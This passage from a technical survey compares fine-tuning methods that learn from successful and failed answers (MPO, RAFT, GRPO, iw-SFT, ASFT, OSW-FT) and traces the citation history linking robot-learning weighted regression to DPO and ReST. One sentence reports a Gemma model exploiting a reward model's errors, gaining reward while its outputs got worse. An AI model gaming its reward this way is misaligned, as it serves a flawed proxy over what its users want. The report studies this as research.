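The model can therefore learn from failures alone, as long as a KL penalty keeps it near the old policy. The derivation also shows the penalty's drawback. Suppose that in the three-action example A always fails and B and C always succeed, so that F is 0.5.

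| Price of the KL penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no best solution | – | – |
| 2, or 1/F | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

With a KL coefficient of 2, training reaches the filter's target, even though the only labeled examples were failures. The KL term supplies the missing information about B and C and adds just enough positive weight to cancel the negative weight on A. With a lower coefficient, training again pushes A's probability down without limit, and with a higher one, A keeps some probability.

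The resulting algorithm, preference-based MPO, uses the same weight on the KL term for all prompts. It can combine the penalty on failed answers with the likelihood of successful ones, and it does not need matched pairs of good and bad answers as DPO does. In most of the experiments, the better half of the samples counted as successes and the rest as failures. When the researchers trained on failures alone, they set the KL weight to 2, the value the derivation gives, and the algorithm learned to control simulated bodies. Without the KL term, training on failures could quickly collapse.

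A task in which a robot had to stack objects using camera images shows how much failures can add to learning from a fixed dataset. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a value function on 140,000 recorded attempts and used it to label the actions in the first 40,000 as good or bad.

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitate all attempts | 24 |
| Imitate good actions only | 27 |
| Imitate all attempts, push down bad actions | 77 |
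| All three signals | 93 |

There were too few good actions to learn from alone, and imitating all the actions copied the mistakes too. The researchers built the dataset to make the effect strong, and they expect a smaller effect in more natural settings.

They also fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a learned reward model. Training on both good and bad answers raised the reward faster than training on either kind alone, and was competitive with DPO. It also led the model to exploit the reward model's errors fastest. Partway through training, the model began to do worse against the original Gemma in comparisons that GPT-4 judged, even though it was earning more reward.

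### Filtering and signed updates compared

Xiong and colleagues compared filtering with signed methods under similar conditions. They trained two models on problems from a collection of about 860,000. In each round they drew 1,024 problems and sampled four answers to each. Their version of RAFT keeps every correct answer. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping, which allow several gradient steps per batch, but it still ignores wrong answers. Their plain REINFORCE also uses clipping, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. The table gives average accuracy on three math tests.

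| Method | Learns from failures? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

GRPO beat RAFT by 4.0 points on the first model, but RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO without training on any failed answers. On the smaller model, RAFT++ closed about two-thirds of the gap. Most of GRPO's lead over RAFT's plain filtering therefore came from how it reuses a batch. Clipping was essential, because a version with the importance ratio but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

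Failed answers mattered more as training went on. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. By then, the output of RAFT++ had lost much of its randomness, so the model explored fewer solutions. Raising the clipping limit on probability increases from 20% to 28% kept more randomness and improved later results.

Xiong and colleagues also removed groups of answers from REINFORCE's training data, and removing the groups in which all four answers to a prompt had failed helped most. Every weight in such a group is −1, so training pushes the model away from the wrong answers but not toward a correct one. GRPO drops these groups automatically because their advantages are zero, and the researchers conclude that this explains most of its improvement over REINFORCE.

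One of their results does not fit this explanation. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation also sets the advantages in all-failed groups to zero, yet this version did not improve the reward. It differs from dropping the uniform groups only in how it weights the mixed ones. With one correct answer in four, plain REINFORCE gives the failures three times as much total weight as the success, while subtracting the mean makes the totals equal. The balance that Le Roux and colleagues identified may also matter here, but the experiment did not test it.

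The small gap between RAFT++ and GRPO seems to conflict with the large benefit of learning from failures in the TOPR and robot-stacking experiments. The age of the data may explain the difference. Xiong and colleagues drew new answers in every round, and with fresh samples, filtering and signed weights initially move the policy in the same direction. The other two experiments trained for longer on fixed data, where filtering can only bring the policy closer to the good answers already in the data.

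### Fine-tuning as a lower bound on expected reward

Old data cause a problem even when every answer in them is correct. The expected reward of a policy π can be written as an average over answers from an earlier policy μ:

J(π) = average under μ of u(y) R(y), with u(y) = π(y)/μ(y).

For any positive u,

u ≥ 1 + log u,

because the line u − 1 touches the curve log u at u = 1 and lies above it everywhere else. If the rewards are not negative, replacing u with 1 + log u can only lower the average. Hence

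J(π) ≥ average under μ of R(y) log π(y), plus a constant that does not depend on π.

With rewards of 1 for selected answers and 0 for the rest, the objective of reward-weighted regression is the same as that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the selected answers. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) uses this argument to explain why fine-tuning on a carefully chosen dataset often works so well. Raising the likelihood of good answers raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

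The bound is exact only while the model is the one that wrote the data.

| Actual ratio u | Credited ratio, 1 + log u | Share credited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 3 | 2.10 | 70% |
| 10 | 3.30 | 33% |
| 100 | 5.61 | 6% |

A good answer that has become ten times as likely contributes ten times as much to the expected reward, but only 3.3 times as much to the bound. Its weight in the true gradient has also grown to 10, but fine-tuning still gives it a weight of 1. The inequality from the 1997 proof is always at least as tight as this bound, but it leads to the same objective, so using it would not change what the model learns.

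The inequality reverses for a negative reward, which also shows why signed weights cause trouble. If a failed answer with a reward of −1 has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, its true contribution is −0.01, but the logarithmic version gives +3.6. That value keeps growing as the answer becomes less likely.

### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

Qin and Springenberg use a choice between two levers to show how a loose bound can limit performance. The left lever gives a reward of 1 on half of its pulls, and the right lever gives a reward of 1 every time. The data come from a policy that pulled each lever equally often. Once the failures are removed, a third of the remaining pulls are of the left lever and two-thirds are of the right. Fine-tuning copies these proportions, which gives an average reward of 5/6, and further training on the same data does not raise it.

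Their remedy, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT), multiplies each example's log-likelihood by the ratio of its probability under a recent copy of the model to its probability under the original policy. The table assumes that each round fits the weighted data exactly.

| Round | Right lever, ordinary fine-tuning | Reward | Right lever, iw-SFT | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
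| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Repeatedly filtering fresh samples would produce the same probabilities. iw-SFT imitates the original method's repeated sampling by weighting old data as if the current policy had drawn it.

The weights can also recover some information from the discarded failures. Left pulls made up half of the original data but only a third of the successes, which implies that they often failed. Drawing this inference requires knowing the original policy. Without it, importance weights can amplify chance differences in the data. Suppose both levers always pay 1, and 55 of 100 recorded pulls happen to be left. Ordinary fine-tuning stops at 55% left. Ten importance-weighted refits to the same data reach 88%, although neither lever is better.

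Long answers make the weights volatile. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip and smooth the weights, and they compute them from a copy of the model that lags behind the one in training.

Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 carefully selected worked solutions from another model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for published results from ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference amounts to three problems. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was 64.1% compared with 60.6%, and the results on MATH were nearly equal. Qin and Springenberg had no access to the model that wrote the solutions, so they used their own starting model as the original policy. The weights therefore measured how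 much more likely each solution had become during training and contained no information about failed solutions.

On simulated robots, Qin and Springenberg could at least estimate the original policy by imitating all the data. They used recordings of three robots from earlier training runs and kept the top 10% of trajectories. Ordinary fine-tuning on these scored 57.6 on average. Sampling better trajectories more often raised the score to 63.5, and adding importance weights raised it to 67.2. Weighting by quality, the original idea of reward-weighted regression, contributed slightly more than the importance weights. IQL, which learns a value function, averaged 70.9. On recordings from expert policies, all three versions of fine-tuning scored almost the same.

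Later comparisons were less favorable. In *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), LLaMA-3.2-3B solved 5.1% of the problems in a MATH test after iw-SFT, compared with 8.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Another drawback, according to that paper, is that iw-SFT has to keep a second model in memory. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that iw-SFT behaved much like its own method during training but ended with worse results. Both papers propose competing methods, but their results suggest that the gains from iw-SFT depend on the model and the data.

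### Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning

*On the Generalization of SFT* proposes a simpler weight for each token in the demonstration, the model's current probability of that token, π. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so very unlikely tokens can cause very large updates. Multiplying by π cancels the division. This method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), needs no second model, but it favors tokens the model already gives high probability. A token with probability 0.5 has 50 times the weight of one with probability 0.01.

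Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, showed that a whole-answer version of DFT corresponds to one choice of weights in the lower bound of Qin and Springenberg. They proved that the resulting bound is tighter than that of ordinary fine-tuning whenever the model assigns some demonstrations a higher probability than others. But DFT gives larger weights to more likely demonstrations, and training on them makes them even more likely. This feedback loop causes the model to concentrate on fewer and fewer examples and drift away from its starting point.

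The ASFT method adds a penalty of 0.05 times KL(π_start‖π), where π_start is the frozen starting model. The table averages the reported scores on three medical tests for LLaMA-2-7B and five math tests for Qwen2.5-7B, after training on 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

| Method | Medical, 10,000 | Medical, 100,000 | Math, 10,000 | Math, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
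| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| Ordinary, with KL penalty | 31.0 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.4 | 26.8 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

On math, the new weights account for most of the improvement, and the KL penalty adds 1 to 4 points. On the smaller medical dataset, neither the weights nor the penalty helped alone, but together they raised the score by more than 10 points. DFT may do badly there because a fact that is new to the model has a low probability and so gets a small weight, even though the model needs to learn it. Adding more medical data slightly lowered ASFT's score, which neither the bound nor the drift explains. The main comparison did not include iw-SFT.

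### Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, weight demonstrations in nearly the opposite way. Their method, OSW-FT, has the current model answer each training question twice and checks the answers. It then trains on an expert's solution with the weight

w = 1 − share of the model's own answers that were correct.

The weight w is 1 if both answers failed, 0.5 if one did and 0 if neither did. The model never trains on its own answers, which are used only to set this weight. Because the expert's solution has a reward of 1 and the model's success rate is the expected reward, w estimates the solution's advantage. The method thus uses a simple form of AWR's baseline, with a linear weight that cannot be negative.

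Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 10,000 multiple-choice math questions with solutions from a much larger Qwen3 model. With GRPO, the model learned from eight of its own answers per question instead of the larger model's solutions. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

| Model size | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | OSW-FT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.0% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 36.2% |
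| 1.7 billion | 56.4% | 52.2% | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| 4 billion | 69.6% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 71.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the middle-sized model worse, while OSW-FT improved it only slightly, so part of OSW-FT's benefit seems to come from avoiding unnecessary changes to the model. On GPQA, OSW-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning by 5 to 9 points at every model size. GRPO did better than OSW-FT on both tests for the two smaller models.

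Smaller updates alone do not explain the gains. In a test with the smallest model and four answers per question, training with random weights that had the same average scored 21.4% on MATH and 15.2% on GPQA, while OSW-FT scored 24.0% and 20.7%. Using two answers per question worked almost as well as using eight, even though with only two, a question the model solves half the time has a 25% chance of getting a zero weight.

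Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the weight is a practical substitute that does not follow exactly from the gradient of the expected reward. It also depends on a reliable check and good expert solutions. With multiple-choice questions, a lucky guess lowers the weight of a question the model has not understood.

OSW-FT gives more weight to questions the model fails, while DFT and often iw-SFT give more weight to demonstrations to which the model already assigns high probability, so the rules give nearly opposite weights to a demonstration far beyond the model's ability. Zhu and colleagues got their gains after limiting drift, and Wen and colleagues got theirs after reducing the weight of solved questions, but neither paper compares the two kinds of weight.

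None of these repairs lets the model test new solutions and learn which of them work. Swamy et al. (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, suggest why this limitation matters most for tasks where checking an answer is simpler than producing one. A reward model can learn the simple check from relatively little data. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are best according to such a check, a much smaller set than the policies that fine-tuning on fixed data could produce.

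## Who cited whom, and who carried the ideas across

Many of the language-model methods described so far resemble earlier robot-learning methods, but the resemblance does not show where the ideas came from. Language-model researchers may have read the earlier papers, worked in robot learning themselves, or developed the same methods independently.

### Six reference lists

Reference lists are the easiest evidence to check. The table covers the papers that introduced STaR, RAFT, DPO and ReST-EM, plus *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) and Meta's *Llama 2* (2023). "Yes" means the paper cites the work at the top of the column.

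| Paper | Dayan and Hinton, 1997 | Peters and Schaal, 2007 | REPS, 2010 | MPO, 2018 | AWR, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues (STaR) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Dong and colleagues (RAFT) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gulcehre and colleagues (ReST) | No | No | No | No, but cites V-MPO | No |
| *Llama 2* | No | No | No | Unconfirmed | No |
| Rafailov and colleagues (DPO) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
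| Singh and colleagues (ReST-EM) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the ReST-EM paper cites the 1997 proof, and none of the six cites REPS. Some have indirect links that the table doesn't show. The reference list of *Llama 2* includes the 2023 pretraining study by Korbak and colleagues, which tested both reward-weighted regression and AWR. Gulcehre and colleagues tried a version of V-MPO, which they cite along with a 2021 paper by Abdolmaleki and colleagues.

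### The same loop from other starting points

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber published Expert Iteration in 2017, and Zelikman and colleagues name it as an inspiration for STaR. In Expert Iteration, a slower expert improves on a network's decisions by searching ahead, and the network then learns to imitate the expert. In STaR, a check against the known answer takes the expert's place.

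Zelikman and colleagues also present STaR as an approximate policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On this view, taking several gradient steps on the same batch is one of the approximations. Dayan and Hinton's proof justifies this better, because it allows any number of steps that bring the policy closer to the filtered distribution. Zelikman and colleagues left the link between STaR and reinforcement learning for future work, but they would have had good reason to mention the proof if they had known it. It does not fully cover STaR, because STaR always chooses the most probable token and uses hints.

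Dong and colleagues started with a procedure that draws K responses, scores them with a reward model and returns the best one, without training the language model. They credit it to two OpenAI papers from 2021. The procedure works well but multiplies the computation needed for every answer, so RAFT trains the model to imitate its own best responses. Their argument for generating new samples comes from offline reinforcement learning theory, in which a fixed dataset has to cover the actions that the best policy would take. Text has too many possible responses for this to be practical.

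Meta's later models use the same selection method. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes drawing 10 to 30 responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward-model score. It cites earlier language-model work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic for this procedure.

Several groups reached this loop within months of each other. Dong and colleagues describe RRHF, a related method by Yuan and colleagues, as independent and contemporaneous. Gulcehre and colleagues call RAFT concurrent work and treat it as a special case of ReST, with one round of fine-tuning per set of samples. By 2023 language models could write acceptable responses and reward models could rank them, so training on the best responses was a natural next step for anyone who found PPO too compute-intensive or unstable.

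### A proof cited after the method worked

Gulcehre and colleagues came close to the 1997 argument without mentioning it. In an appendix, they describe each round of ReST as removing the low-scoring samples from the data distribution and then finding the policy with the smallest KL divergence from what remains. These are an E-step and an M-step. Their own reason for expecting improvement is that a threshold at or above the current average reward leaves samples that are better than average.

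Later in 2023, Singh and colleagues simplified ReST and presented the result as expectation-maximization, citing Dayan and Hinton's 1997 proof as well as Peters and Schaal. Tom Le Paine, a lead author on ReST, commented on an early draft. But the idea for the project seems to have come from experiments. According to the paper's list of contributions, four of the researchers had noticed that model-written solutions were effective training data for Minerva, Google's family of math models, which motivated the research. The citation shows that the team knew about the proof when they wrote the paper, but not that it led them to the method.

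Citations and a shared collaborator also connect the 2007 robot arm to ReST-EM through work on language that began well before large language models. Singh and colleagues report that Mohammad Norouzi and colleagues built on reward-weighted regression in 2016 to train machine-translation models. Other researchers used a reward-weighted likelihood to train small language models on the models' own outputs, a method called iterative maximum likelihood. They applied it to translation, simple math and semantic parsing, which turns sentences into formal queries. Rishabh Agarwal, one of the three leaders of the ReST-EM project, had published a paper of this kind with Norouzi in 2019.

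Singh and colleagues give two reasons for not using the older method, iterative maximum likelihood. It alternates between sampling and fitting on small batches, which takes a lot of compute with a large model, and the model can drift far from its starting point. Their method, ReST-EM, collects a whole dataset before each fit and starts each fit from the base model.

### What the DPO authors wrote about their own work

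The most direct evidence of weighted regression's influence is the author statement at the end of the DPO paper. According to it, Archit Sharma "initiated the discussion on using weighted regression methods as an alternative to PPO". Sharma also wrote an initial analysis connecting DPO with weighted regression and unlikelihood training.

This connection is easy to miss in the rest of the paper. The related work section covers language models, preference-based reinforcement learning and bandit problems, but not weighted regression. The paper cites Peters and Schaal's paper and AWR only for a formula, and its experiments include unlikelihood training but no regression with exponential weights.

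The statement also limits how much of DPO can be credited to weighted regression. Rafael Rafailov proposed using autoregressive reward models, which score a response token by token, and derived the DPO loss. Eric Mitchell contributed to the early discussions of these reward models and wrote the first implementation. Weighted regression seems to have prompted the search for an alternative to PPO, but DPO's new step, treating the language model itself as a reward model, came from a separate discussion.

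Three of DPO's six authors had already used weighted regression in their own research. In 2020, Mitchell, Rafailov and Chelsea Finn worked with Xue Bin Peng and Sergey Levine, two of AWR's authors, on a version of advantage weighting for simulated robots that adapt to new tasks using recorded data.

A 2024 study by Tajwar and colleagues made the missing comparison with reward-weighted regression. Its co-authors included Sharma, Rafailov, Finn, Stefano Ermon and Aviral Kumar, another AWR author.

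### A formula credited to the wrong paper

DPO starts from the tilted policy, which maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues cite four earlier works for this solution: Peters and Schaal's 2007 paper, AWR, and two language-model papers that Tomasz Korbak co-wrote. Peters and Schaal derived their method through expectation-maximization, but their paper includes no KL limit or penalty.

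The mistake is understandable, because the target of the 2007 algorithm is a tilted policy. Commands sampled from the old policy and weighted by an exponential of their reward follow exactly that distribution. But the paper doesn't show that the tilted policy is the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence, which is the result DPO relies on. Peters, Mülling and Altün derived this result in 2010 for REPS, with a limit on the divergence from the latest policy. Emanuel Todorov had already published a version with a penalty instead of a limit in 2006, for control problems.

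The error does not affect DPO's mathematics, because the paper's appendix derives the solution in full. The AWR paper it cites also contains a derivation from a KL limit. REPS is two references away, since Rafailov and colleagues cite *Sequence Tutor* for the penalized objective, and *Sequence Tutor* cites REPS.

The name "reward-weighted regression" has drifted as well. The table shows the weights that five papers use under this name.

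| Paper | Weight of an example |
|---|---|
| Peters and Schaal, 2007 | exp(−τ × cost), with τ recomputed in every round |
| Duan and colleagues, 2016 | Return minus the lowest return in the batch |
| Štrupl and colleagues, 2021 | Expected return |
| Korbak and colleagues, 2023 | exp(reward/β), with β fixed for each task |
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | exp(reward) |

The two language-model papers keep the exponential but drop the rule for adapting the temperature, and Singh and colleagues' definition has no temperature.

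This difference matters for interpreting the weak result for reward-weighted regression in the toxicity experiment by Korbak and colleagues, who fixed the temperature at 1. If the training text was about as toxic as the plain model's output, the 2007 rule would have lowered the temperature to about 0.014 in the first update. A completely toxic sentence would then have had almost no weight, and a sentence with a toxicity of 0.01 would have had about half the weight of a harmless one. Such strong selection could have caused other problems, but the experiment provides little evidence about the algorithm that Peters and Schaal published.

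### Researchers who worked in both fields

Citations don't show what researchers already know from their own work. The table lists some researchers who published on policy improvement for robots and control, and later on language models.

| Researchers | Robots and control | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Abbas Abdolmaleki, Jost Tobias Springenberg | MPO, 2018; V-MPO, 2019 | Extension of MPO to rejected answers, 2024 |
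| Gerhard Neumann | Advantage-weighted regression with Jan Peters, 2009 | TROLL, 2025 |
| Nicolas Le Roux | Analysis of PoWER, 2016; operator view of policy gradients, 2020 | Prompt optimization, 2023; TOPR, 2025 |
| Eric Mitchell, Rafael Rafailov, Chelsea Finn | Advantage weighting for new tasks, 2020 | DPO, 2023 |
| Caglar Gulcehre, Nando de Freitas | Critic Regularized Regression, 2020 | ReST, 2023 |
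| Igor Mordatch | Decision Transformer, 2021 | ReST-EM, 2023 |
| Drew Bagnell, Jeff Schneider | KL divergence between trajectories, 2003 | Separate papers on fine-tuning: Swamy et al., 2026; Tajwar and colleagues, 2024 |

The link between robot learning and language model fine-tuning is strongest where a researcher kept working on the same mathematical problem. Abdolmaleki and Springenberg extended their own algorithm, and Springenberg then worked with Chongli Qin on importance-weighted fine-tuning.

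Neumann had also worked on related methods before TROLL. He worked with Peters and Herke van Hoof on extending REPS, and in 2021 he and Philipp Becker, the first author of TROLL, helped develop a similar projection for robot policies.

Le Roux's interest in weighted regression predates TOPR by almost a decade. In 2016 he interpreted PoWER as a form of expectation-maximization and extended this kind of method to negative rewards. In 2023 he and Alessandro Sordoni helped write a paper on a method for improving the prompts of frozen language models, which Singh and colleagues describe as based on expectation-maximization and similar to RAFT. TOPR returned to negative rewards in 2025, this time for a language model's failed answers.

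Other connections show only that some people who knew weighted regression also worked on language models. Francis Song, Aidan Clark and Jack Rae, who co-wrote V-MPO, later worked on Gopher, a DeepMind language model, but pretraining such a model does not require weighted regression. Song also co-wrote a 2022 paper on math word problems that Gulcehre and colleagues describe as similar to STaR. Mordatch co-wrote the Decision Transformer paper, which used filtered behavior cloning as a baseline. He was also one of about 40 co-authors on the ReST-EM paper, whose contribution list names him without describing his individual role.

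### An algorithm that crossed over and lost

Gulcehre and colleagues designed ReST so that any offline reinforcement learning loss could be used after the filtering step, and they compared several on machine translation. They tested a version of V-MPO, a method from robot learning, but decided against it. This version had a learned value function and an added KL penalty for moving away from a clone of the policy that generated the data. The weight of this penalty fell from 1 to 0.00001 during training.

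Gulcehre and colleagues found that, on Chinese-to-English translation, ordinary likelihood training on the filtered samples scored higher on the reward model than the V-MPO version or any other loss they tried. Q-learning and return conditioning in the style of Decision Transformer did not notably improve on supervised training. The researchers suggest that value functions are hard to learn when the only reward comes at the end of a sentence. They add that translation has no random transitions, so the more complex losses offer little advantage over imitation.

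Human raters' ranking of the methods differed from the ranking by reward-model score, and the V-MPO version did well with the raters. The researchers credit its value function and KL penalty with keeping it from overfitting to the reward model. They still made plain likelihood the default, because they judged methods mainly by reward-model score and treated the reward model's errors as a separate problem.

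ReST's row in the citation table is misleading. Two of its authors, Gulcehre and de Freitas, had co-written Critic Regularized Regression, which weights recorded robot actions by their estimated advantage. They and Ksenia Konyushkova, another ReST author, had also worked on the 2020 study that applied the method's binary variant to robot data scored by a learned reward model. ReST also combines a binary filter with a learned reward model, but it cites neither paper. Other papers that cite no robot learning work could have similar connections to it, although STaR and RAFT at least explain their methods in terms that do not depend on it.
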